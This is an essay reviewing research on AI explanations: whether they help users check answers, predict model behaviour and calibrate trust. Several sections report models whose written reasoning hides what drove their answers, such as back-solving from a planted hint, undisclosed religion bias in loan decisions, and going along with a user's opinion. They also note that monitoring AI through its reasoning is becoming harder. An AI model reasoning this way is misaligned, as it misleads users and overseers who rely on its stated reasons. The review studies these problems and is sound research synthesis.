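Whether explanations help may depend on whether they make an answer easier to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it does this, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a related finding that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

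The law-school questions fit this account well. Readers can check each sentence of an explanation against the argument on the screen, but they have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the different results. It remains a conjecture, because the written explanations of the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have differed in quality from those of the law-school questions.

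The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues are more direct tests, because the researchers controlled who saw evidence and who saw explanations. In both, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had sources or passages than when they had only an explanation. Irons and colleagues also found that the type of support made little difference to accuracy for simple details such as a place name. For lists and summaries, which take more work to check, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. This comparison was exploratory, and the kinds of detail differed in more than how hard they were to check.

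Making an explanation easier to read may not make it easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured what they call error verifiability. They divided answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater could judge it correctly without an explanation. For each group, they found the share of answers that raters judged correctly after seeing the explanation, and the score is the average of those four shares. Each group counts equally, so a rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, however accurate the system is.

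Small language models served as the raters in the main tests. Rewriting explanations as numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language did not consistently raise the score, and every rewrite lowered it on school arithmetic. Expressing doubt only about the model's least confident answers worked no better than expressing doubt about all its answers. Adding new information worked better. The score rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when a model compared a solution to a mathematics problem with alternative solutions and pointed out the inconsistencies. It rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked the claims in factual explanations and marked the doubtful ones.

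Zhu and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models were harder to catch. They suggest that training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. But more capable models make their remaining mistakes on harder questions, where a rater would struggle even with a perfectly plain explanation. The comparison between models doesn't separate these two causes.

Prior knowledge probably also matters, though researchers can't assign it at random. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was before showing them the answer:

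| Participant's view of the problem | Judged correctly with no explanation | Judged correctly with arguments for and against | Range across all four kinds of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 61.5% | 61.5 to 79.2% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 64.0% | 51.8 to 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 56.7% | 51.2 to 58.9% |

No kind of explanation improved accuracy among people who already knew the answer, but every kind was associated with higher accuracy among the others. Two-sided arguments did best when people thought they might solve the problem, and reasoning traces did best when they couldn't. Some combinations of group and explanation had few judgements, so the overall pattern is more credible than the ranking of explanations.

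Other comparisons also suggest that explanations help most when they supply something the reader lacks. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading judged 83.6% of solutions correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies. Explanations helped people detect deception because they carried information that people had not been using. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, since they added hardly any information. Explanations of income and exam predictions may have failed in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues because participants already had the facts in front of them.

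Expertise only partly protects users from accepting wrong answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when participants saw only the AI's label, tutors followed wrong labels 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5% of the time. The two groups no longer differed significantly when they saw written reasoning without highlighting of the text.

Two-sided content might also explain the success with the law-school questions. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, so readers may have found reasons to prefer an option the model hadn't chosen. The study did not test this explanation. To test it, an experimenter could show some participants the comments on all four options and others only the comment on the model's choice.

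The AI was right 60% of the time on both the law-school questions and the visual puzzles, so its error rate can't explain why explanations helped with the questions but not the puzzles. None of these experiments varied the error rate on its own, but it strongly affects whether a given change in acceptance is worthwhile. If the acceptance rates from the conservation articles held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 95% of answers correctly with explanations and 90% with the full article. However, they would accept more than twice as many wrong answers with explanations as with the full article. The explanations would therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For a student deciding whether a headache needs emergency care, accepting "it's only a migraine" when it's wrong is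 far more than four times as harmful as rejecting it when it's right.

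## Do explanations help users predict what the system will do?

The student with the headache might wonder whether the chatbot would still have told him to go to hospital if the pain had built up over a day. His belief about this is accurate if it matches what the chatbot would do, even if the chatbot would be wrong.

An explanation of a system's behaviour is faithful if it reports what actually produced that behaviour. Faithfulness is different from honesty about the world, since a chatbot can give its real opinion about a headache but support it with reasons that did not influence that opinion. Researchers can rarely observe what produced an answer, so they usually test faithfulness indirectly. If an explanation names the real causes, it should help readers predict what the system will do when those causes change. Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict what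 the system will do on other inputs.

A faithful explanation may be too technical to help users predict what a system will do. Reasons that the system made up afterwards may still help if they fit its behaviour closely enough.

### A test in two phases

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the test with two patients who differ only in age. Suppose a model judges that a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure does not have heart disease. A predictor sees this case and the model's answer, then has to guess the model's answer for an otherwise identical man in his sixties. With so little information, the predictor may assume that the model shares their own opinion or that it will give the same answer again.

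In the second phase, the predictor also reads the model's explanation. If the explanation mentions that the man is young for heart disease, the predictor has a reason to expect a different answer for the older man. If it mentions only the normal readings, the predictor will probably stay with "no". The researchers then give the model the older man's case. If the model answers "yes", age made the difference, and only the explanation that mentioned age would have helped the predictor.

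A predictor can be right about one case by luck, so researchers average over many:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points. The normalised gain is 9/30, or 0.30, because the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A normalised gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative one means the explanations misled people on balance.

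### Human predictors

Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was GPT-4, and then predicted the robot's answer to a changed version of the question. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions.

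People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after they saw explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 0.05. Participants appear to have answered the same questions in both phases, so seeing them again may account for some of the extra confidence.

| Change to the question | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
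|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | Whether an animal is a good pet, then the same question with the information that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a word | Whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | Whether the king of France visited Berlin, then whether a president would if France had no king | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity | Whether all birds fly, then whether some do | 82% | 84% |
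| New question by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |

Explanations helped most when the change added context, and hardly at all when a language model had written the new question. Each row covers only 100 questions, though, so the largest gain is six more correct predictions. When the change reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation.

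Participants also wrote down how they had reached their predictions. They tended to predict correctly when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, and struggled when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. Some explanations drew people away from a correct prediction. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous, but it did not.

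Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The models could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, a model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match half the time. Language models are therefore a doubtful substitute for human readers, but all the experiments below used them as predictors.

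### Model predictors

Mayne and colleagues obtained more favourable results. They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and asked a question with two possible answers about each. Five language models then predicted the answers for 7,000 pairs of cases. For most topics, the second case in a pair was another real one from the same data that differed from the first in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 0.11 to 0.37.

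The benefit of explanations varied greatly by subject. The average normalised gain was 0.43 for predictions about diabetes and 0.06 for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, four men would die if a car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong.

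Some prediction errors come from randomness in the model's answers rather than from the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of faithfulness ignore how models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect for two models by calculating the score of an ideal predictor who always names the model's most likely answer. That predictor would reach a normalised gain of 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations achieved about 0.35 for each. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

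A sensible explanation might help predictors even if it came from a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations improved predictions more than these substitutes did in all five model families, by 0.02 to 0.04 in normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes achieved around 90% of the gain, so most of what predictors learned could have come from an unrelated model reasoning about the same patient.

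The form of an explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared explanations that models wrote themselves with lists of the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. They identified these parts by altering the input and measuring how the output changed. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage.

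| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 points |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4.5 points |
| Influential evidence that another model had reworded | about 2 points |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 point |

Neither family of explanations was consistently better. Step-by-step reasoning helped users most, but pointing to one sentence of the passage helped much more than the reasons models gave after answering. More fluent wording did not help. Step-by-step reasoning may not be the best on other tasks, because in the earlier test with yes-or-no questions it did no better than reasons written afterwards.

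Much of the reasoning's value came from what it revealed about the passage. In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when the Eastern office was founded, so the predictor correctly expected the model to give no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied that hint. Llama 3's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points, and still raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by 18 points.

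### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can train models to do well on the test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) adds a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion on the answer. A second language model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts how the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce the rewritten version and less likely to produce the original.

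One user asked about a woman who ate a doughnut her husband had been saving, and added that they thought this was no big deal. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but agreed, writing that the matter was minor. It did not state that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it called the act inconsiderate and wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and it still agreed with the user.

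Hase and Potts score the predictor by

score = √(influences detected × non-influences correctly dismissed)

where both terms are shares. A predictor that never suspects the cue scores 0, however rarely the cue matters. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the predictor detected 87% of the answers that the cue had changed, up from 12%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases.

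For ordinary changes to a question, as opposed to planted cues, the gain was only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on cues didn't carry over to ordinary changes, and it hardly helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The method works well when the trainer already knows which influence to look for, but a user puzzled by an answer usually doesn't know what to look for.

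In *Self-CTRL*, Pres and colleagues (2026) train a model to give accurate general descriptions of itself. In their simplest experiment, the model learns to produce flips of an imaginary coin with a certain bias, and separately has to state that bias. The reward is again the logarithmic score, measured against the model's own flips, so a model that produces heads 70% of the time does best by stating a bias of 70%. For ten coins left out of this training, the R² between stated and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect.

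Pres and colleagues also studied refusals. According to its description of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, but it complied when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training can fix such a mismatch by changing the description or the behaviour. When the researchers changed the descriptions, the normalised gain on 400 borderline requests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the predictor, rose from −0.09 to 0.81. In another test, Gemini used the descriptions to write requests that the model should refuse, and the model refused 92% of them, up from 36%.

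Changing the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but it did not make the model easier to predict (the normalised gain was −0.29). Training can also produce vague descriptions. Models often drifted towards claiming that they always follow the principle "be safe", which fits almost anything they do. To discourage this, Pres and colleagues used language models with conflicting ethical outlooks to judge the descriptions, since these judges would disagree about what a vague rule requires.

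This method suits refusals because there are two outcomes and one rule can cover many requests. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, where the causes are much more varied. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names had evidently misled it about the range.

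Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such investigations and trained two models to give the resulting explanations of their own behaviour. Five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits to a conversation would change what the trained models did. Explanations the models gave before this training helped none of the predictors. After training, explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. Strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation, so they had more accuracy to lose by believing these explanations.

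Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. When a model classifies patients from a short list of features, there are few possible reasons for its answer, but there are many possible reasons for odd behaviour in a long conversation. Users also need explanations most when they see that kind of behaviour.

Training the same two models on a narrower task worked better. They learned to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour, yes or no, and improved even on types of conversation that were not in the training data. They roughly matched Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. But in a further experiment with two small models, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself when trained on the same records. This does not support the idea that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, although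 such a test might not detect the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured.

### What written reasoning leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's reasoning trace often doesn't show how it reached its answer, though readers may assume it does. In one case, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

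Such hints are artificial, but similar omissions occur without them. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The model picked it in 4 of 30 responses when it was last. A reader who believed the stated reason would have expected the order to make no difference.

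In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university applications, changed one attribute at a time, and checked whether the models' reasoning cited it. When they varied a sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, it treated the same level of debt as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

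That last figure probably overstates the omissions. The reported p-value implies that about 350 decisions changed in either direction, while the net shift was only about 90. Many of the changes may have been random variation between runs, in which case an explanation that left out religion would be accurate. Still, the model cited religion in only about 43 of the changed cases, so its explanations left out religion for at least half of the net shift. These omissions would barely affect an average simulatability score, because someone who ignored religion would still predict the decision correctly for most applications.

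*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports tests of 15 open models that were given a preference for one side of a question. When the models' answers matched the preference, their reasoning was less likely to disclose that they had followed it if the preference was implied rather than stated. Disclosure was also less likely if the preference came from a tool's output rather than an identically worded user message. A user who has an AI agent search the web may therefore get less warning when a web page sways the answer than when their own opinion does.

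Developers also rely on written reasoning when they use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the text it uses to plan them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

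## How much should a user trust an explanation?

A user who can't see what produced an answer still has to decide how far to believe it. The basic entropic model leaves this decision out, because its receiver trusts every message completely. *A Reputation Game Simulation* puts it back. In the game, simulated agents tell one another how honest they think the others are, and some of them lie. An agent who hears a message works out what to believe if it is honest and what to believe if it isn't, then mixes the two:

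updated belief = y × (belief if honest) + (1 − y) × (belief if not)

The trust weight, y, is the probability that the message is honest. For an AI system, it must be the probability that the message is both honest and informed, though the agents in the game ignore whether it is informed. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, a chatbot says 90%, and the user's trust weight is 0.7. The user should believe 90% if the message is honest and informed, and stay at 50% if it is worthless. Weighting these by trust gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so the user should believe there is a 78% chance of rain.

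The next day's weather is evidence about whether the message was good. Rain had a probability of 0.9 if the message was good and 0.5 if it was worthless. By Bayes' rule, the trust weight rises from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.78, or about 0.81, if it rains, and falls to 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.22, or about 0.32, if it stays dry.

How much of this carries over to the next message depends on what the user thinks the chatbot is like. If it is either always good or always worthless, the user should start the next day at 0.81 or 0.32. The agents in the game assume instead that each speaker is honest some fraction of the time, and they estimate that fraction from counts:

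reputation = (honest messages + 1) / (all messages + 2)

Six honest messages and two lies give a reputation of 0.7. A ninth message that was 81% likely to be honest raises it only to 0.71 (7.81/11), and one that was 32% likely to be honest lowers it to 0.67.

An agent can also give messages from the same speaker different weights. It starts from the speaker's reputation, r, and adjusts for signs of lying:

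y = r / [r + R × (1 − r)]

Here R is how many times more likely the signs are if the message is a lie than if it is honest. Some agents treat surprise as a sign of lying. They measure how far the message would move their beliefs, divide that by the median for recent messages, then square the result and halve it to get R. If surprise is the only sign, a message three times as surprising as the median gets a weight of 0.34 when the speaker's reputation is 0.7.

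Liars can exploit this habit. If they flood an agent with extreme claims until the median triples, the same message is no more surprising than usual, and its weight rises to 0.82. In the simulations, the agents who were most sceptical at first were converted most strongly. The most honest agents were also the most likely to end up with the lowest reputation, because they stuck to their own beliefs while the group's opinion moved elsewhere. These are only possible scenarios from a very simple model, but a user who trusts a chatbot more whenever it agrees with them has a similar weakness, since a chatbot can easily be agreeable. The game's "smart" agents resist manipulation better by checking whether a message looks like the speaker's own opinion or a slightly altered version of the listener's.

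### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation gives the user something else to judge, which is whether the reasons look convincing. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, set out how much that should count. They are concerned with scientific results produced with generative AI, but the rule applies to any answer. A convincing explanation multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

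ratio = P(convincing if right) / P(convincing if wrong)

Right answers usually come with convincing explanations, so the ratio depends mostly on how often wrong answers come with them too. The table uses made-up percentages for a system that is right 80% of the time, so the user starts with odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right.

| What the user finds | How often if right | How often if wrong | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
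|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is fluent | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 81% |
| The explanation is not fluent | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 67% |
| A step survives checking | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 93% |
| A step fails the check | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 22% |

In this example, a fluent explanation raises the probability that the answer is right by one percentage point, while a successful check raises it by 13. An explanation's length deserves little weight for the same reason as its fluency. The likelihood ratios measured in real experiments can be low. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, when someone accepted an answer after reading an explanation, the odds that it was right rose by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 3.5 when they had the full article.

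Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that polishing an explanation can't add evidence. Information about the truth passes from the data to the text to the reader's impression, and by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no step can add to it. Better writing can still reduce how much is lost, for example by making an error easier to spot. A second model that grades the explanation adds evidence only if it brings in information of its own, such as a source it has looked up.

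A convincing explanation can be weak evidence that an answer is right if the system picked it from several attempts. Suppose 30% of explanations for wrong answers look convincing, and the system writes five for each answer and shows the best. If the attempts are independent, at least one explanation for a wrong answer will look convincing 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Even if right answers always produce a convincing explanation, they are then only 1.2 times as likely to produce one as wrong answers are, and a user who was 80% confident in the answer should become 83% confident.

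Training on people's preferences may have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues tested a small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, on school arithmetic throughout its training. Raters missed some wrong answers when they saw the answer alone. With the explanation, they caught 72% of these before preference training and 60% after it, though the later mistakes may have been harder to catch.

### The system, the subject or the single answer

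The starting figure of 80% comes from a record of the system's past accuracy, and the user has to choose which record to use. A system that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about history and 50% of the time about tax. If the user checks a step in its explanation and finds no error, as in the table, they should be 98% confident in the history answer and 76% confident in the tax answer.

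*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person can both trust and distrust the same system. It can be appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) likewise adopts a definition under which a source is an authority only for a particular person, subject, time and goal.

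A system's record in one subject is more relevant than its overall record but usually shorter. By the formula from the reputation game, 80 right answers out of 100 give an estimate of 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Eight out of 10 give 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A reasonable compromise is to start from the overall record and give more weight to the system's results in the subject as they accumulate.

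To judge which of two new answers on the same subject deserves more trust, a user needs something that varies from answer to answer, such as a successful check or the system's stated confidence. A record of past answers can't settle this because it applies equally to both.

### Learning to correct a system's confidence

A system's stated confidence can be consistently too high or too low and still inform someone who knows how to interpret it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to do this. Each of 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They were immediately told whether it was, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so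 only the stated confidence could help participants judge the AI's answer.

The AI was "right" half the time in all four versions. The first two columns of figures follow from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used to generate its confidence.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Judged correctly in trials 1–10 | Judged correctly in trials 41–50 |
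|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers, baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to confidence (w). If the AI states a confidence c, the user thinks it is right with probability v, where

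ln[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c/(1 − c)]

After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the user's error, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. The change in w is also proportional to ln[c/(1 − c)], so the user learns more about how to interpret the AI's confidence from a confident answer than from an unsure one.

By their estimates, people started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65% and a stated 90% to mean about 89%. With the learning rates for the overconfident AI, one mistake made at 90% confidence lowers the 89% to about 82%. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to nearly 3, so people took 50% to mean about 13% and 90% to mean over 98%.

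The reversed AI was much harder to judge. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants correctly judged no more than 60% of its answers, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed with the reversed AI had mostly stopped using the confidence figure (their w was about 0) without learning to reverse it. Li and Steyvers attribute the failure to slower learning about confidence, but this nearly restates the result, because they had selected these participants by how little they had learned.

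The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a user who made ideal use of it could have judged 97% of answers correctly. Even the standard AI was badly calibrated in a way that helped, because answers it gave with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. The language models that Steyvers and colleagues studied earlier gave much weaker signals, so a user would learn less from each trial. Participants also got feedback within seconds, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never find out whether it was right. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder when feedback comes late or not at all.

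### Deferring to a system with a good record

If a system is clearly more reliable than its user, the user might do best to simply adopt its answer. The strict version of this view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, holds that the output of a proven system should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. Suppose a system correctly answers 90% of yes-or-no questions on some subject, and the user alone correctly answers 70%. Whenever the user overrules the system, they rely on the less reliable source. The user may also have only the system's record to go on when it can't explain its answer in terms they understand.

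Lange prefers a total-evidence view, in which the user gives the system's output heavy weight but also considers their own reasons. In this example, if the user and the system make mistakes independently, the system is right in 95% of the cases where they agree and 79% of those where they disagree. The user should choose the system's answer either way, so the argument from track records is correct about which answer to pick. But a user who discarded their own opinion would be 90% confident every time, even when a disagreement should make them less sure.

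Lange lists four conditions under which a user should withhold or reconsider deference:

- The question lies outside the subject in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition would apply to the student with the headache if he had forgotten to mention that brain bleeds run in his family. He could add this and ask again.

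When none of the conditions applies, the user defers. In practice this is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing all the evidence, and it relies on users to recognise the exceptions, which they may do badly. When participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues departed from a model's answer, they were right less often than the model was on the same questions. But *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. Which of these mistakes does more harm depends largely on how much better the system is than its user.

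Lange judged in 2025 that few systems deserved this kind of deference, though some narrow medical-imaging systems came close. Newer models are more accurate, but Lange also requires continuing checks on a system's reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applies, and greater accuracy doesn't provide either of these.

### When distrust is healthy

A system's good record may not be enough to justify trust if the people who run it have different interests from the user's. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict customers' illnesses and raises their premiums accordingly. Although independent agencies have certified the system, a customer still has reasons to distrust it, because the insurer profits from overestimating risks, the customer can't see how the system works, and perhaps no machine should make such a decision. Paaßen and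 colleagues call such justified caution healthy distrust. They say an accurate explanation can strengthen this distrust, for instance by showing the customer that the predicted risk depends on something it shouldn't.

In this example, whether the score is accurate is a separate question from whether the insurer should use it this way. If audits show that 30% of customers with a score of 30% fall ill, the customer has good reason to believe the score but may still fight the premium. The insurer's motives matter more to what the customer should believe when nobody has checked the outcomes. They also matter when the system chooses what to report, since even an honest system can steer a user by its choice of topic.

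General suspicion can also lead users to reject good answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 participants received a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Zhu and colleagues cite it among studies in which such measures reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. A warning that applies equally to every answer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Distrust is more useful when users direct it at something specific, such as a subject the system handles badly or a claim that would benefit the system's owner.

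### Whether explanations can calibrate trust at all

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should not rely on explanations to decide how much to trust a system. The argument covers explanations produced after the fact for opaque systems, including language models. According to the paper, an explanation that closely follows the system's computation is too complicated for most users, and one simple enough to understand leaves out or misstates what the system did. If an explanation could be both complete and easy to follow, the system would not be opaque.

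In one experiment, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and a biased AI that explained its predictions lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them notice the bias. This is evidence that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but the figure alone doesn't show that they reduced accuracy further, because the biased predictions could have caused the whole drop. In another study, people trusted genuine explanations about as much as placebo explanations with no useful content.

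As an alternative, Afroogh and colleagues want communities of experts to test and certify AI systems. They compare this to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Trials showed that the drug works, so doctors have used it safely for decades without fully understanding how.

The dilemma is strongest for users who want to know how the system reached its answer. Users who want to know whether the answer is right can often use an explanation that doesn't describe the computation, because even an unfaithful explanation can contain a step worth checking. The students with the law-school questions apparently used explanations this way.

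*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. Participants often used the evidence they were given to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. This result supports giving users evidence to check at least as much as it supports giving them explanations.

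Certification can't replace this kind of checking. A system may be certified as right 95% of the time, but users still can't tell which answers are wrong. The comparison with a drug also works better for a program that reads one type of scan than for a chatbot. Doctors give acetaminophen for a few known purposes, while people ask chatbots about many subjects, including some on which nobody has tested them.

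### Systems that say "I don't know"

Users could easily decide how much to trust a system that answered only when it was certain to be right. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general system can avoid ever being wrong only if it can say "I don't know".

In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 as quickly as possible from two treatments that deliver the drug at different rates. The solution is to use only the faster treatment. A specialised program can solve every problem of this kind if each one comes in a single agreed wording. A system that reasons as people do also has to accept equivalent wordings, including those that describe a number by giving a computer program that prints closer and closer approximations to it.

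If the two rates agree to a thousand digits, those digits don't show whether the rates are equal or one is slightly higher. A system that always answers must stop reading at some point, and someone who has its code can write a question in which the rates first differ after that point, making the answer wrong. Bastounis and colleagues prove that such a system will give infinitely many wrong answers, however much time and memory it has. They also prove that no checking program can detect these errors with a probability above one half on every input.

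A system that can stop without an answer avoids this. It works for a set number of minutes, then outputs either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single solution. But it still needs the time limit, because no program can determine in advance which questions it will never answer.

Under the proof's very high standard, a single error anywhere makes a system untrustworthy. It doesn't rule out a system that is right about 95% of the questions people actually ask and reports 95% confidence. Some of the errors the proof guarantees would be harmless. If the rates of two treatments differ only after a thousand digits, the patient wouldn't notice the extra time the slower one takes.

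Saying "I don't know" also withholds whatever the system does know. In the dose example, it would teach nothing to the user with flat beliefs, whereas "there is a 10% chance that you need 2 units" would make that user's beliefs match the system's. The student may stay at the cinema if he hears only that the chatbot can't tell what is wrong with him, but hearing that there is a 10% chance of a bleed would give him a good reason to leave for the hospital. Saying "I don't know" is therefore best suited to questions where a wrong answer is harmful and the system has no reliable probability to offer.

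A system can also explain why it is unsure of its answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compares such explanations with the usual ones, which justify a verdict. The hypothesis was that explaining uncertainty would be more useful to people checking facts and would reduce overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which appears to describe the same study, reports no significant difference in how useful people found the two kinds. Participants who said they relied more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who relied on it less made more use of the evidence.
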